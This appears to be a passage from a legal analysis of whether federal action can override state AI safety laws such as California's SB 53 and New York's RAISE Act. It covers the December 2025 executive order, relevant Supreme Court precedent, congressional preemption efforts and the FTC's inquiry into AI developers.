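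President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy, and the department set up the task force in January 2026. The order listed interstate commerce and preemption as possible grounds for suing. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

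An executive order can direct federal officials to sue a state, withhold some funding or propose regulations, but it does not by itself cancel a state statute. President George W. Bush told state courts to review certain convictions after an international court ruled against the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this instruction did not override Texas's rules on appeals. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the court added that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not displace state law.

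A developer's best reply is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also concerned a California disclosure law. The law required insurers to publish information about policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period. The Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's approach to settling Holocaust-era claims, which relied on agreements he had made with foreign governments. The administration could argue that competition with China also makes AI a matter of foreign policy, but a general wish for American companies to lead in AI is a much weaker basis for striking down a state law.

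The order also called for the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state rules. An agency can override state rules only within the powers Congress has given it, and the commission's powers concern communications such as telephone and broadcasting. A standard for how laboratories test AI models would face a serious challenge on that ground.

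No suit by the task force against SB 53 or the RAISE Act appears to be public. To win one, the federal government would still have to prove one of the constitutional objections, because creating a task force gives it no new legal argument. But defending a suit could be expensive for a state, and a temporary order could stop its attorney general from seeking penalties for months.

Congress could settle the matter, but it has struggled to agree. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Supporters then tried to add preemption to the annual defense bill, but congressional leaders left it out in December 2025, shortly before Trump signed the order.

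Later proposals include the American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act, which would suspend many state AI laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a federal program to test advanced models. Neither is known to have become law by early December 2026. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce them. New York is therefore likely to begin enforcing the RAISE Act before Congress decides whether to override it.

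The prospect of a federal statute gives attorneys general a strong reason to add consumer-law claims. The ten-year ban that the House passed exempted general laws that treat AI like other technology. A similar statute could end a case under SB 53 but not claims under the UCL or New York's section 349. An attorney general who had sued only under the AI act would then have to file a new suit or ask to add claims, perhaps after a time limit had passed.

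### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The federal government is also investigating AI companies under its own consumer law. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported in October that the FTC had confirmed subpoenas to both companies over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency had begun the inquiry that summer and reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

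The FTC is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, which resembles the states' powers under the UCL and section 349. Its inquiry does not displace state cases, and federal and state governments have often pursued the same company, as the FTC and New York did with YouTube. A state can collect penalties that the FTC often cannot, because the commission can generally seek a civil penalty only if a company has broken a specific rule or an earlier order.

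The inquiry makes it harder for a developer to argue that federal policy bars states from examining its safety claims, since a federal agency is examining them too. But if the FTC ordered a company to test its models in a particular way, the company could cite that order to challenge a state judge's conflicting instructions. In New York, it might also claim section 349's defense for conduct that complies with federal rules. Neither argument would excuse a late report under the RAISE Act unless the federal order made it impossible to report on time.
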